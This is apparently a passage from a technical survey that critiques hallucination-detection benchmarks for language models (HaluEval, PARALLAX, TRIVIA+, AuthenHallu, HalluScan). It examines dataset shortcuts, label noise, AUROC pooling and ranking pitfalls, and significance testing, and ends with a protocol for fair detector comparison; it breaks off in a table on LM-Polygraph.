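To build *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) created 10,000 examples each for question answering, dialogue and summarisation. For question answering, they took questions and right answers from HotpotQA and told ChatGPT to write plausible wrong answers. They gave it the right answer, the supporting text and several ways to go wrong, such as contradicting the text or misunderstanding the question. ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers to each question and chose the more plausible one.

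The right answers are mostly short names, while ChatGPT often wrote the wrong answers as full sentences. The instructions limited a wrong answer to about five words more than the right one, but ChatGPT sometimes exceeded this limit. One question asks which city 750 7th Avenue and 101 Park Avenue are in. "New York City" would be enough, but the wrong answer is a 13-word sentence that repeats both addresses and places them in Albany.

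To remove the difference in length, *FlashAttention with Statistics* kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers at each length, which left only 1,108 of the 10,000. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) notes that HaluEval's wrong answers also tend to share more words with the source than the right ones do. The paper therefore treats high overlap as a sign of hallucination, although overlap would normally suggest that an answer is faithful.

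A model needs training examples to exploit these patterns fully. In the original tests, ChatGPT judged one randomly chosen answer per question and was right 62.6% of the time, or 76.8% when given the supporting text. When Chen and colleagues trained the much smaller Mistral 7B on HaluEval, it reached an F1 of 0.996. A trained detector's high score on HaluEval is therefore weak evidence that it can detect hallucinations elsewhere.

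HaluEval's questions are still usable. *CHORD* keeps them and their supporting texts but has the tested model write its own answers, without showing it the invented ones. HaluEval also has a less artificial part, with 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies to user requests. Three people labelled each reply, and 977 (19.5%) contained hallucinations.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues that even when the model writes its own answers, detectors can score well using only the question, for instance by recognising which questions are hard. Pairing each question with a right and a wrong answer prevents this but makes scores like semantic entropy useless.

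### PARALLAX

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tried to measure how much such shortcuts have inflated published results. They ran 22 detectors on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, but only four of those detectors on two of the datasets with 11 other models. They describe four of the datasets as supplying the answers (HaluEval, TruthfulQA, the medical set MedHallu and a set of legal questions) and the other two as live generation (RAGTruth and HaluBench).

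The table gives some of their AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. INSIDE is the method called EigenScore earlier. Activation variance trains a probe on how much the hidden states vary across ten samples.

| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
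| INSIDE | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Text-similarity control | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |

#### The text-similarity control

The control in the last row has no access to the model. It compares the words of two answers, giving rare words more weight:

$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}), \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ the reference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude from its AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval that any detector with a similar score is probably exploiting differences in the text.

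The word count is better evidence of a shortcut than the control, because it uses only the answer. The control also uses the reference answer, which a real detector doesn't have. If the right answer in the dataset is the reference itself, its similarity to the reference is 1, and almost any wrong answer will score lower. The control could therefore do well even if the wrong answers had no distinctive style. Its formula also gives one number for each pair of answers, whereas AUROC is calculated from a score for each answer.

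#### Generating the answers live

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also repeated one HaluEval test using answers the model wrote itself instead of the supplied ones. Their probe, DRIFT, averages the hidden states over the answer at four of the model's upper layers and learns from the differences between layers. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 on the supplied answers to 0.62 on the model's own.

This is a more direct test than the control, because the detector and the source of the questions stayed the same. But the loss of stylistic clues may not explain the whole drop of 0.34, because the model's own errors may also be harder to detect than errors it would never have made.

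#### Transfer between datasets

To see whether DRIFT had learned something general, Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained it on each dataset and tested it on all six:

| Trained on | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HaluEval | 0.640 | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.725 |
| MedHallu | 0.489 | 0.401 | 0.482 | 0.531 | 0.507 | 0.327 |
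| TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.518 | 0.595 | 0.480 | 0.522 | 0.586 |
| Legal | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.496 | 0.478 | 0.464 | 0.346 |
| RAGTruth | 0.452 | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.307 |
| HaluBench | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.595 | 0.481 | 0.522 | 0.804 |

Most results are close to chance when a probe is tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on. The best is 0.725, for a probe trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench. Hussain and Kantarcioglu cite this as good transfer between datasets of the same kind, but they classify HaluEval as supplied text and HaluBench as live generation. A simpler explanation is that about two-thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval. Transfer failed in both directions between RAGTruth and HaluBench, the two datasets they classify as live generation.

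DRIFT's scores on the diagonal, where it was trained and tested on the same dataset, should roughly match its main results, but they don't. On HaluEval, it scores 0.640 on the diagonal, 0.96 in the main results and 0.91 in a table of statistical checks. On MedHallu, the three scores are 0.401, 0.55 and 0.89. These discrepancies make it hard to know how much worse DRIFT performs on a new dataset.

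#### Is RAGTruth really unsolved?

Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that every method has an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results include 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for the detector PRISM. Even if the test used only 100 answers, guessing would rarely produce an AUROC above about 0.62, so the 0.78 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Activation variance scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute to myths that the model repeats confidently. That would make sense for a score computed without training, but a probe trained on labels should have learned which direction indicates an error, so the result could be a mistake.

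ReDeEP, a detector tested outside *PARALLAX*, scored 0.737 with Llama 2 7B and 0.727 with Llama 2 13B on all of RAGTruth's test answers, most of which came from other models. Internal signals can therefore work on RAGTruth, even if most of the detectors in *PARALLAX* failed there.

#### Who wrote the "live" answers?

"Live generation" does not describe either dataset well. RAGTruth's answers are natural, but they come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three Llama 2 models, none of which is among the 12 models in *PARALLAX*.

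HaluBench is less representative of what models produce in normal use. Of its 14,900 examples, 10,000 come from HaluEval, the dataset that Hussain and Kantarcioglu consider most contaminated. Another 4,000 come from four question-answering datasets, and for half of these GPT-4o subtly changed the reference answer to make it wrong but plausible. The only natural errors are in the 900 examples from RAGTruth, of which 160 are hallucinated.

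A figure in *PARALLAX* shows the text control at about 0.50 on live data, but the main table lists 0.77 for HaluBench and no value for RAGTruth. The higher number is probably correct, since the paper's text also gives DRIFT a lead of 0.144 over the control. HaluBench therefore looks more contaminated than TruthfulQA or MedHallu by the paper's own measure. *FlashAttention with Statistics* reaches a similar conclusion without using reference answers. A simple classifier given only the words of the answer had an AUROC of 0.842 on HaluBench.

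The difference between natural and planted errors also affected the detector in *Lynx*, a version of Llama 3 70B trained on 2,400 examples, half of them with altered answers. Training raised its accuracy on HaluBench from 80.1% to 87.4%, but lowered it on the RAGTruth part of that benchmark from 83.8% to 80.2%, which is below the 82.2% that a program would score by accepting every answer.

#### What remains of the findings

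HaluEval can be solved without detecting hallucinations. The word count and the trained Mistral model independently support this. DRIFT's fall from 0.96 to 0.62 also supports it, but that result comes from one detector and one model, and the conflicting figures make the size of the fall uncertain.

The trained probes also consistently beat SelfCheckGPT on HaluBench. Across the 12 models, DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.879, compared with 0.557 for SelfCheckGPT. But a detector can score 0.842 using only the words of the answer, so this lead may be due more to style than to information in the model about its errors. On TruthfulQA, where the control was weaker, SAPLMA averaged 0.706 and SelfCheckGPT 0.539. This is better evidence that hidden states carry information about truth, although the models didn't write the text in either benchmark.

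Apart from the HaluEval rerun, *PARALLAX* mostly tested detectors on other models' text, so its results do not show how well detectors work on live answers in general.

### TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues list seven properties that a good benchmark should have:

- errors that models made naturally
- test labels checked by people
- long source texts
- training labels with realistic mistakes
- both contradictions and unsupported additions
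- answers from several models
- questions from several subject areas

None of the 23 existing benchmarks that Chen and colleagues examined had all seven properties. RAGTruth had six, lacking only the training labels with realistic mistakes. They then built TRIVIA+ to have all seven, so it naturally comes out best. They acknowledge that other properties, such as covering several tasks, could matter too.

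TRIVIA+ has 3,224 answers to questions from five datasets, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The source texts average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 for RAGTruth's question-answering part. Three models wrote the answers: Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a large commercial model that Chen and colleagues can't name for legal reasons.

To find more hallucinations, the researchers chose questions on which the commercial model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference. Because of this selection, the 35% of answers labelled unfaithful is not an everyday hallucination rate. Detectors performed similarly on answers with very low and slightly higher scores, but both groups were below 0.1, so detectors might still perform differently on errors that closely resemble the reference.

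#### How people labelled the answers

Eighteen trained annotators decided whether the source supported, contradicted or didn't mention each sentence. A fourth label covered sentences that made no relevant claim. For about a third of the data, two people labelled each answer, and up to four more joined if they disagreed. After the researchers removed the least reliable annotators, three people labelled each of the remaining answers. As in many other benchmarks, the whole answer counts as unfaithful if one sentence is unsupported, even if that sentence is true.

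The task was difficult even for trained annotators. Individually, they were right about 77% of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.46. If three of them made independent mistakes on a yes-or-no label, the majority would be right about 87% of the time. Removing weak annotators should have raised this figure, but the final labels probably still contain a fair number of mistakes.

#### A plain judge does well

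Chen and colleagues compared a trained detector with simpler methods on natural and manufactured errors. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a carefully written prompt but no examples. SelfCheckGPT also used Claude to produce the samples, so it measured whether an answer agreed with Claude's samples, not the confidence of the model that wrote the answer.

| Detector | HaluEval AUROC | RAGTruth AUROC | TRIVIA+ AUROC | HaluEval F1 | RAGTruth F1 | TRIVIA+ F1 |
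|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B, trained on each dataset | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.906 | 0.586 | 0.795 | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |
| LLM judge | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the lower F1 scores on natural errors, but F1 also depends on how common errors are. A detector that flags every answer has an F1 of 0.67 if half the answers are wrong, as in HaluEval, and 0.30 if 18% are, as in RAGTruth's question-answering test set. The judge's F1 fell from 0.825 to 0.617 between these two datasets, although its AUROC rose slightly. The trained model's AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.871, as expected if it had relied on clues found only in HaluEval.

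The judge had the highest F1 on TRIVIA+, but its lead was small. The researchers chose the other two detectors' thresholds on the test data, which inflates those detectors' F1. SelfCheckGPT had a higher AUROC than the judge, but the judge's AUROC is limited because it gives only yes-or-no verdicts and so can't rank the answers it flags.

All the detectors had lower F1 scores on long texts. The judge's score fell from 0.712 for sources under 1,000 characters to 0.621 for sources over 5,000, and the trained model's fell from 0.725 to 0.504. Part of this drop is again due to the error rate, which is 40% for short texts and 28% for long ones, so flagging everything would give F1 scores of 0.57 and 0.43.

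### Wrong labels in the test and training data

TRIVIA+ comes with four sets of deliberately imperfect labels. The first comes from an LLM judge. For the second, the researchers picked annotators at random and inserted all of their labels that differed from the final ones. For the third, they inserted individual dissenting labels at random, and for the fourth, they flipped labels at random. They aimed for 15% wrong labels, but the LLM's labels were only 74.9% accurate.

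They first graded the same detectors with each set of test labels. The table gives the F1 scores. The judge in this comparison had three solved examples in its prompt.

| Test labels | SelfCheckGPT with Claude | Judge with examples | Trained Mistral 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Final human labels | 0.675 | 0.692 | 0.663 |
| LLM judge's labels | 0.763 | 0.929 | 0.708 |
| All dissenting labels of randomly picked annotators | 0.678 | 0.682 | 0.664 |
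| Random dissenting labels | 0.644 | 0.636 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.611 | 0.613 | 0.620 |

With an LLM's labels, the judge with examples appears nearly perfect. Those labels seem to come from the same judge without the examples, since both have an accuracy of 74.9% against the human labels. The version with examples is therefore marked correct when it repeats the other version's mistakes. Its lead over the trained model is 0.03 with human labels and 0.22 with the LLM's. Random label flips lower every score, but they don't favour the judge in this way.

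The researchers also trained Mistral 7B on each set of imperfect labels and tested it on the human labels. Its F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. Chen and colleagues say in their introduction that realistic mistakes are significantly more harmful than random ones. But random flips gave the lowest F1 here, and they later report no significant difference. The drop is also small for a test set of 645 answers. Adding examples with wrong labels to the judge's prompt made almost no difference.

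### Errors in real conversations

TRIVIA+ has natural errors, but its questions come from existing datasets. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM–Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) instead uses questions that people had put to chatbots. Its benchmark, AuthenHallu, contains 400 conversations from April to August 2023, each with two questions and two replies.

Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 exchanges, or 31.4%. The rate was 60% for questions about mathematics and for those about dates and times. In one conversation, a bat and a ball cost $1.20 together and the ball cost $0.20 more than the bat. The model calculated that the bat cost −$0.50.

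The 31.4% rate depends on a broad definition of hallucination. It includes 85 replies that conflicted with the user's request, such as a general description of amphetamine in reply to a question about how to make it. Without this category, the rate would be 21%. Three annotators labelled half of the conversations, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.59, and one of them labelled the rest alone.

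The sample isn't fully representative of chatbot use either. The researchers kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges, and left out requests for stories and code because replies to them are hard to judge. They also chose the conversations closest to the centre of each topic group, which probably excluded unusual requests. The chatbots date from 2023, so the rate is weak evidence about current ones.

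Six open models then judged the replies without any source text. The best, Qwen3-32B, had an F1 of 0.639 and missed 35% of the hallucinations. Flagging every reply would have given an F1 of 0.48. Majority votes among several models never beat Qwen3-32B alone, which suggests that the models often made the same mistakes. Showing a model the first exchange when it judged the second helped Qwen3-32B slightly but lowered the F1 of the other five.

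## What must be held fixed to compare detectors fairly across tasks?

A published score describes a detector together with the benchmark on which it ran. Belikova and Rykov write this as

$$S(d;B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu_B\big(\Pi(d(x,y,E)),\ \ell\big)\big].$$

The detector $d$ receives an input $x$, an output $y$ and any evidence $E$ that the benchmark supplies. A conversion step, $\Pi$, puts the detector's result in the same form as the benchmark's labels, for instance by applying a threshold or combining claim scores into one score for the whole output. The metric $\mu_B$ compares the converted result with the label $\ell$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the benchmark's examples. The formula suits accuracy better than AUROC, which compares pairs of outputs instead of grading each one separately. With either metric, only $d$ describes the detector, and changing any other part can change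 the score.

Two scores are therefore comparable only if the examples, labels, units of text, conversion steps and metrics are similar enough. These often differ between the papers that introduced the detectors. Li and colleagues list the original settings for each detector they tested. The first test of SelfCheckGPT used biographies written by GPT-3, while the first test of SAPLMA used OPT-6.7B and LLaMA2-7B with statements about subjects such as cities and animals. The tests shared no model or dataset, so their results don't show which detector is better.

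### Models, prompts and sampling

Changing the evaluated model alone can reverse the ranking of two detectors. In Li and colleagues' question-answering tests, perplexity had a higher average AUROC than self-evaluation, a form of P(True), with Llama-3.1-8B (0.76 against 0.72), but a lower one with Qwen3-8B (0.67 against 0.77).

The prompt should also be held fixed. Asking for full sentences instead of names puts detectors that compare words at a disadvantage, and example answers can change how long replies are and how often the model refuses.

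Decoding settings can hide a model's uncertainty from a detector that relies on sampling. Suppose a model gives three one-token answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1, five samples will agree 17% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of the leading answer to 0.91, and five samples will then agree 62% of the time. Semantic entropy is therefore zero on most such questions, although the model has not changed.

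The number of samples matters just as much. With two samples, the text-only version of semantic entropy can take only two values, one for agreement and one for disagreement. Suppose two samples disagree on 60% of the questions the model gets wrong and 20% of those it gets right, which gives an AUROC of 0.70. If those rates apply to every question in each group, hundreds of samples per question would separate the groups almost perfectly. A single-pass detector with an AUROC of 0.80 would therefore rank above semantic entropy with two samples but below it with hundreds.

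A limit on answer length can create errors that are easy to detect. If the program cuts off a maths answer at 200 tokens, before the model has reached a result, the labeller will probably mark it wrong. A detector that only counts tokens would catch all of these errors, because the truncated answers are longer than any complete one.

Detectors with the same name may not compute the same thing. Li and colleagues' version of length-normalised entropy uses the log-probabilities of sampled answers, but if those are missing it uses the log-probabilities of the main answer, which ranks answers exactly as perplexity does. With Qwen3-8B, length-normalised entropy and perplexity have identical AUROCs on 13 of 17 datasets, so the fallback was probably used there. If so, comparing the two detectors on those datasets would not show whether sampling works better than a single pass, because both scores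 would come from the main answer.

### Shared outputs, labelled data and baselines

Every detector should score the same outputs. Li and colleagues generate each answer once, together with five samples, and store them with the token probabilities and hidden states. All the detectors use this stored data, so none benefits from easier answers or more favourable samples.

Detectors also need a common rule for missing scores. Li and colleagues' code sets stated confidence to 0.5 if it can't find a number in the reply, while EigenScore returns an invalid score if it has fewer than two usable samples. If a researcher drops the invalid cases for one detector only, that detector is tested on a different, and possibly easier, set of cases.

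White-box detectors cannot access the internals of a closed model, but some can run on a separate open model that reads the same text. Belikova and Rykov ask researchers to report when they do this, because the hidden states then come from a model that did not write the answer.

#### How much labelled data each detector uses

Li and colleagues split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Trained probes can therefore learn from labelled answers to the same kind of question they are tested on, whereas perplexity uses no labels. This comparison is useful to someone who has labelled data for the task, but less informative about a new task, where the probe would have to rely on labels from elsewhere.

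The division between trained and untrained detectors isn't always clear. MIND, a neural network that reads hidden states, originally learned without human labels, and Li and colleagues list it as unsupervised in their overview table. But according to their implementation notes, they trained it on answers labelled correct or hallucinated. HaloScope also uses training labels to choose how many dimensions to keep, which direction means "wrong" and where to set the threshold. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend that papers report the source of a detector's supervision and the method used to set its threshold.

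Related questions, such as those about one SQuAD article, should stay on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise a probe can score higher by recognising the subject.

#### Baselines that can reveal a shortcut

The earlier version of *HalluScan* includes three simple baselines: random scores, a detector that flags everything, and one that always predicts the more common label. All three have an expected AUROC of 0.5 on any dataset, so they show chance performance but not whether a benchmark is easy to solve by other means.

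Answer length and a classifier that reads only the question are more informative baselines. For tests that combine several tasks, researchers can add a baseline that scores each output only by which task it came from. If any of these baselines does as well as a new detector, the detector's AUROC is weak evidence that the detector finds errors.

### Counting the whole cost

A time limit can change how detectors rank by AUROC. Li and colleagues found that semantic entropy took about 4.4 seconds per answer and perplexity took 0.05, so a one-second limit would exclude semantic entropy however well it performed. They measure the time for preparation, training and scoring separately.

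Leaving out the work of generating samples can make a detector seem to need far less computation than it does. The earlier version of *HalluScan* lists self-consistency and semantic entropy as taking less than a millisecond and no calls to a language model, but both compare two sampled answers, which a model has to generate first. The paper's routing system sends 45% of questions to these two methods and reportedly needs half the computation of checking every answer with an entailment model. The true saving is smaller unless the samples already exist for another purpose.

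How to count computation that detectors share depends on how they will be used. If a service has already generated five samples for one detector, a second sampling detector can reuse them and adds little computing time. Measuring seconds per answer also leaves out the training data that some methods in Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark need. For trained probes, papers should report the number of labelled answers as well as the computing time.

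### Why pooling tasks can mislead

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in each of two tasks. It gets 10 wrong in task A and 90 wrong in task B. A detector gives every answer in A a score of 0.1 and every answer in B a score of 0.9.

Within each task all the scores are tied, so AUROC is 0.50. But a researcher who pools the 200 answers has 100 wrong ones and 100 right ones, which form 10,000 pairs:

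- In 8,100 pairs, the wrong answer is from B and the right one from A, so the order is correct.
- In 100 pairs, the wrong answer is from A and the right one from B, so the order is incorrect.
- In 1,800 pairs, both answers are from the same task and tie.

The pooled AUROC is

$$\frac{8{,}100 + 0.5 \times 1{,}800}{10{,}000} = 0.90.$$

The detector's scores separate the harder task from the easier one, but they don't distinguish wrong answers from right ones within either task. Switching to PRR doesn't solve the problem, because with ties broken at random, the detector's PRR is about 0 within each task and 0.80 on the pooled answers.

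Pooling can also hide a good detector. Suppose another detector gives right answers a score of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.9 in task A, but 0.1 and 0.3 in task B. This could happen if the score rises with length and the answers in A are much longer.

| Detector | AUROC, task A | AUROC, task B | AUROC, pooled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recognises only the task | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Moderately good, with the same score distributions in both tasks | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
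| Perfect within each task, with different scales | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

The pooled figure matters to someone who must use one threshold for all tasks, because the detector in the last row would need a separate threshold for each. But the pooled figure is a poor measure of how well a detector finds errors within a task.

Real benchmarks can differ just as much in difficulty. In the later version of *HalluScan*, 93% of answers to TruthfulQA were wrong, compared with 2.5% of answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A score based only on which of these two datasets an answer came from would have an AUROC of 0.95 on the 400 answers combined.

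### Separate scores, means and ranks

Scoring each task separately avoids the pooling problem but doesn't show which detector is best overall. With many datasets, almost any detector will look best on a few. Papers therefore usually add a summary.

A plain mean gives every dataset the same weight, including those with very few errors. It also gives more weight to tasks with more datasets. Of Li and colleagues' 17 datasets, eight are for question answering and one is for summarisation, so question answering makes up 47% of the overall mean and summarisation 6%.

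This affects which detector comes first. With Qwen3-8B, the two highest overall means belong to SAPLMA and MIND:

| Way of summarising | SAPLMA | MIND |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean AUROC over 17 datasets | 0.757 | 0.742 |
| Mean AUROC over eight kinds of task | 0.731 | 0.747 |
| Mean AUROC over 16 datasets, without HotpotQA | 0.745 | 0.752 |
| Datasets on which it beats the other | 8 | 9 |

SAPLMA leads only in the first row, and that lead comes from HotpotQA, where its AUROC was 0.95 and MIND's was 0.58. The HotpotQA test seems to have been very small. All 17 AUROCs listed for this model and dataset are multiples of 1/128, as one would expect from 64 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, which eight of each would give. With so few answers, MIND's 0.58 would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.3.

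Mean ranks limit the influence of one extreme result, but they ignore how large the differences are. Suppose detector X scores 0.81, 0.81 and 0.55 on three datasets and detector Y scores 0.80 on all of them. X has the better mean rank, 1.33 against 1.67, even though it leads by only 0.01 on the first two datasets and trails by 0.25 on the third.

Ranks also depend on which other detectors are compared. Suppose a researcher adds three detectors that score below Y on every dataset, with 0.50 on the first two and 0.60 on the third. X drops from second to fifth on the third dataset, which raises its mean rank to 2.33. Y's mean rank stays at 1.67, so Y now places ahead of X.

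Calculating PRR separately for each task before averaging puts the tasks on a common scale, but the same PRR can represent very different benefits. A perfect ranking raises the average accuracy along the rejection curve by about 0.35 over a random ranking when half the answers are wrong, but by only 0.02 when 2% are wrong. A PRR of 0.5 therefore means a gain of 0.17 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. When errors are rare, a few changes in the ranking can also change PRR substantially. A mean PRR over trivia and translation still combines correctness with a quality metric such as COMET.

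A reasonable compromise is to average a detector's scores across the datasets within each kind of task, then average those results across the kinds of task, and publish all the separate scores too. No single weighting suits everyone, since a translation company has little use for AUROC on trivia.

### Fixing the direction of a score

A detector's definition should state in advance whether a high score means the model's output is right or wrong. Reversing the score changes an AUROC of 0.40 to 0.60. If researchers choose the direction after seeing the test labels, no detector can have an AUROC below 0.5, and useless detectors will on average have one above 0.5.

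The bias is largest in small tests. With eight right and eight wrong answers, random scores have an average AUROC of 0.50 if the direction is fixed, but about 0.62 if the researcher always picks the better direction. With 300 of each, picking the better direction gives an average of about 0.52.

Li and colleagues' detailed results for four models include more than 1,100 AUROCs, none below 0.50. Many are between 0.50 and 0.55, so at least a few should have fallen below 0.50 by chance. Li and colleagues may have reversed some scores after seeing the results. If so, the weakest detectors look better than they are, especially on datasets with few errors.

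Researchers can use labels to choose a direction if the labels come from the training set, as they did in Li and colleagues' work with contrast-consistent search. The choice then counts as part of the detector's supervision.

#### Three reversed scores in *HalluScan*

The later version of *HalluScan* reports that three of its six methods tended to rate correct answers as more likely to be hallucinated than wrong ones. These were semantic entropy, an LLM judge and retrieval-augmented verification, which looks up evidence for each claim. The paper reverses their scores after comparing them with the labels. It suggests that small models word correct answers in more varied ways than wrong ones, which would raise semantic entropy on correct answers.

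The pooled results are weak evidence that the scores were backwards. After the correction, the AUROCs were 0.527 for semantic entropy, 0.510 for the judge and 0.454 for retrieval. If the paper reversed every score, they were 0.473, 0.490 and 0.546 before. On 600 outputs, a useless detector could easily score from 0.45 to 0.55, so the results for semantic entropy and the judge are consistent with no signal. For retrieval, the reversal would have made the pooled result worse. The scores may still have been backwards within one of the datasets.

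#### Why the two versions disagree

The earlier and later versions of *HalluScan* describe the same six methods but recommend different ones.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated models | Four, with 8 to 32 billion parameters | Four, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters |
| Questions | 24 | 150 |
| Samples per question | 2 | 5 |
| Main summary | Mean of separate AUROCs | AUROC on 600 pooled outputs |
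| Best method | Entailment, 0.88 | Self-evaluation, 0.688 |
| The other version's best method | Self-evaluation, 0.57 | Entailment, 0.584 |

So many things changed that no single change can explain the difference. The switch to pooling doesn't fully explain it, because the later version also reports means of separate AUROCs. Self-consistency has the highest of these means, 0.686, so entailment must have scored lower.

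The small number of questions is one likely reason. In the earlier version, each separate AUROC came from one model's answers to eight questions. If four of the eight answers are wrong, random scores will rank the eight perfectly one time in 70, and the study had 72 combinations of method, model and dataset. Chance is unlikely to explain the entailment method's perfect AUROC on TruthfulQA with all four models, but that result still rests on the same eight questions.

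It is also unclear what the entailment model compared those answers with. The earlier version describes the evidence as coming from the input context, but TruthfulQA doesn't supply any passages. If the program used the reference answers, the detector had information it wouldn't have in normal use.

The method also seems to have changed. In the earlier version, it used a language model to split each answer into claims and took 18.5 seconds per question. The later version describes it as needing no extra passes through a language model. The two figures for "entailment" may therefore come from different detectors.

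### How certain is a difference?

A confidence interval shows how much a result might vary with a different sample of questions. The bootstrap is a common way to calculate one. The researcher draws outputs at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, then computes AUROC on the new set. The researcher repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the AUROC values form the interval.

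Bootstrap intervals can be too narrow when errors are scarce. The later version of *HalluScan* reports an AUROC of 0.932 for self-consistency on ARC-Challenge, with an interval from 0.883 to 0.976. But the models made only five errors on that dataset, all by the same model, and the bootstrap can only resample those five. If they happened to have similar scores, the interval will be too narrow. A standard approximation gives a wider interval of about ±0.15.

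To compare two detectors, the researcher should compute the difference between their scores on each redrawn set. This paired test is more precise than comparing two separate intervals because an unusually hard question usually affects both detectors. If several outputs answer the same question, the researcher should redraw questions together with all their outputs. The 600 outputs in *HalluScan*, for example, come from 150 questions, so they provide less evidence than 600 unrelated outputs would.

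The number of wrong outputs needed to tell two detectors apart rises quickly as their AUROCs get closer. The table shows how many a test needs, along with an equal number of correct outputs, for an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The correlation is between the two AUROC estimates.

| True AUROCs | Separate outputs for each detector | Same outputs, correlation 0.5 | Same outputs, correlation 0.8 |
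|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 and 0.75 | 680 | 340 | 140 |
| 0.80 and 0.78 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 800 |

If 10% of outputs are wrong, a test needs about 2,500 outputs, containing about 250 errors, to distinguish a detector scoring 0.80 from one scoring 0.75 at a correlation of 0.5. A typical test of 400 questions is too small to rank detectors that differ by 0.02.

Testing many pairs of detectors creates false discoveries. Seventeen detectors form 136 pairs, so even if none of them differed, about seven pairs would appear significant at the 5% level. Researchers can require stronger evidence for each pair. The earlier version of *HalluScan* did this with the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons.

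That version found entailment significantly better than every other method, but there are reasons for doubt. Each comparison used 12 pairs of AUROCs, so the smallest p-value the test can produce is about 0.0005, or 0.005 after correction for the 11 comparisons in the table. The paper lists two corrected values below 0.001, so at least those two must be wrong. The test also treated the four models as independent, although they answered the same questions. The later version showed that a significant result on one set of models may not hold on another.

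None of these intervals account for variation between runs. Changing the random seed changes the samples, the split between training and test data, and a probe's initialisation. Li and colleagues used one seed throughout. If a probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds, the difference between two such probes has a standard deviation of about 0.028 with one run each. Averaging five runs of each reduces this to about 0.013.

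### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Before running anything, choose the datasets and decide how much weight each kind of task will have. Write down the direction of every score, the number of samples and what the program does when a score is missing.
2. Have each evaluated model answer every question under one prompt, decoding rule and length limit per task. Store the answers, samples, token probabilities and hidden states, and give all detectors the same material.
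3. Label the outputs with one rule per task and check a sample by hand. Report the number of correct answers, errors and refusals on each dataset.
4. Keep questions about the same document on one side of the training and test split. Use only training and validation data to choose layers, thresholds and directions, and state how many labels each detector used.
5. Run answer length, a question-only classifier and a score that knows only the task as baselines.
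6. Calculate AUROC for yes-or-no labels and PRR for graded quality separately on each dataset. Average first within each kind of task and then across them, and check whether the winner changes when any one dataset is left out.
7. Compare detectors with a paired bootstrap that redraws whole questions, and repeat the sampling and training with at least five seeds. If the interval for a difference includes zero, don't declare a winner.
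8. Report the time per answer with the extra samples included, and give the cost of training and labelling separately.

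## Which detectors do best on which tasks, and do they transfer?

The two broadest comparisons of detectors have different winners, partly because they tested different detectors. In LM-Polygraph, by Vashurin and colleagues, sequence probability did well on short answers, and disagreement between sampled outputs did better on summaries. In OpenHalDet, by Li and colleagues, probes trained on labelled answers usually came first. LM-Polygraph didn't test such probes, and OpenHalDet didn't test the degree matrix, one of the best detectors in LM-Polygraph, so neither benchmark shows whether the probes are better than the degree matrix.

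### Answers, translations and summaries in LM-Polygraph

Vashurin and colleagues tested 28 scores on seven datasets: CoQA, TriviaQA, MMLU, the maths set GSM8K, XSum, and French–English and German–English translation from WMT. They generated the outputs with Mistral 7B and the 12-billion-parameter Stable LM 2. Neither model had instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. The prompts for TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8K included five solved examples, while those for translation and XSum had none.

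The table gives PRRs for Mistral over the first half of the rejection curve. The grades for CoQA, TriviaQA and XSum come from AlignScore, while MMLU answers are marked right or wrong.

| Detector | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | XSum | German–English, COMET | German–English, AlignScore |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sequence probability | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Perplexity | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.47 | −0.15 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
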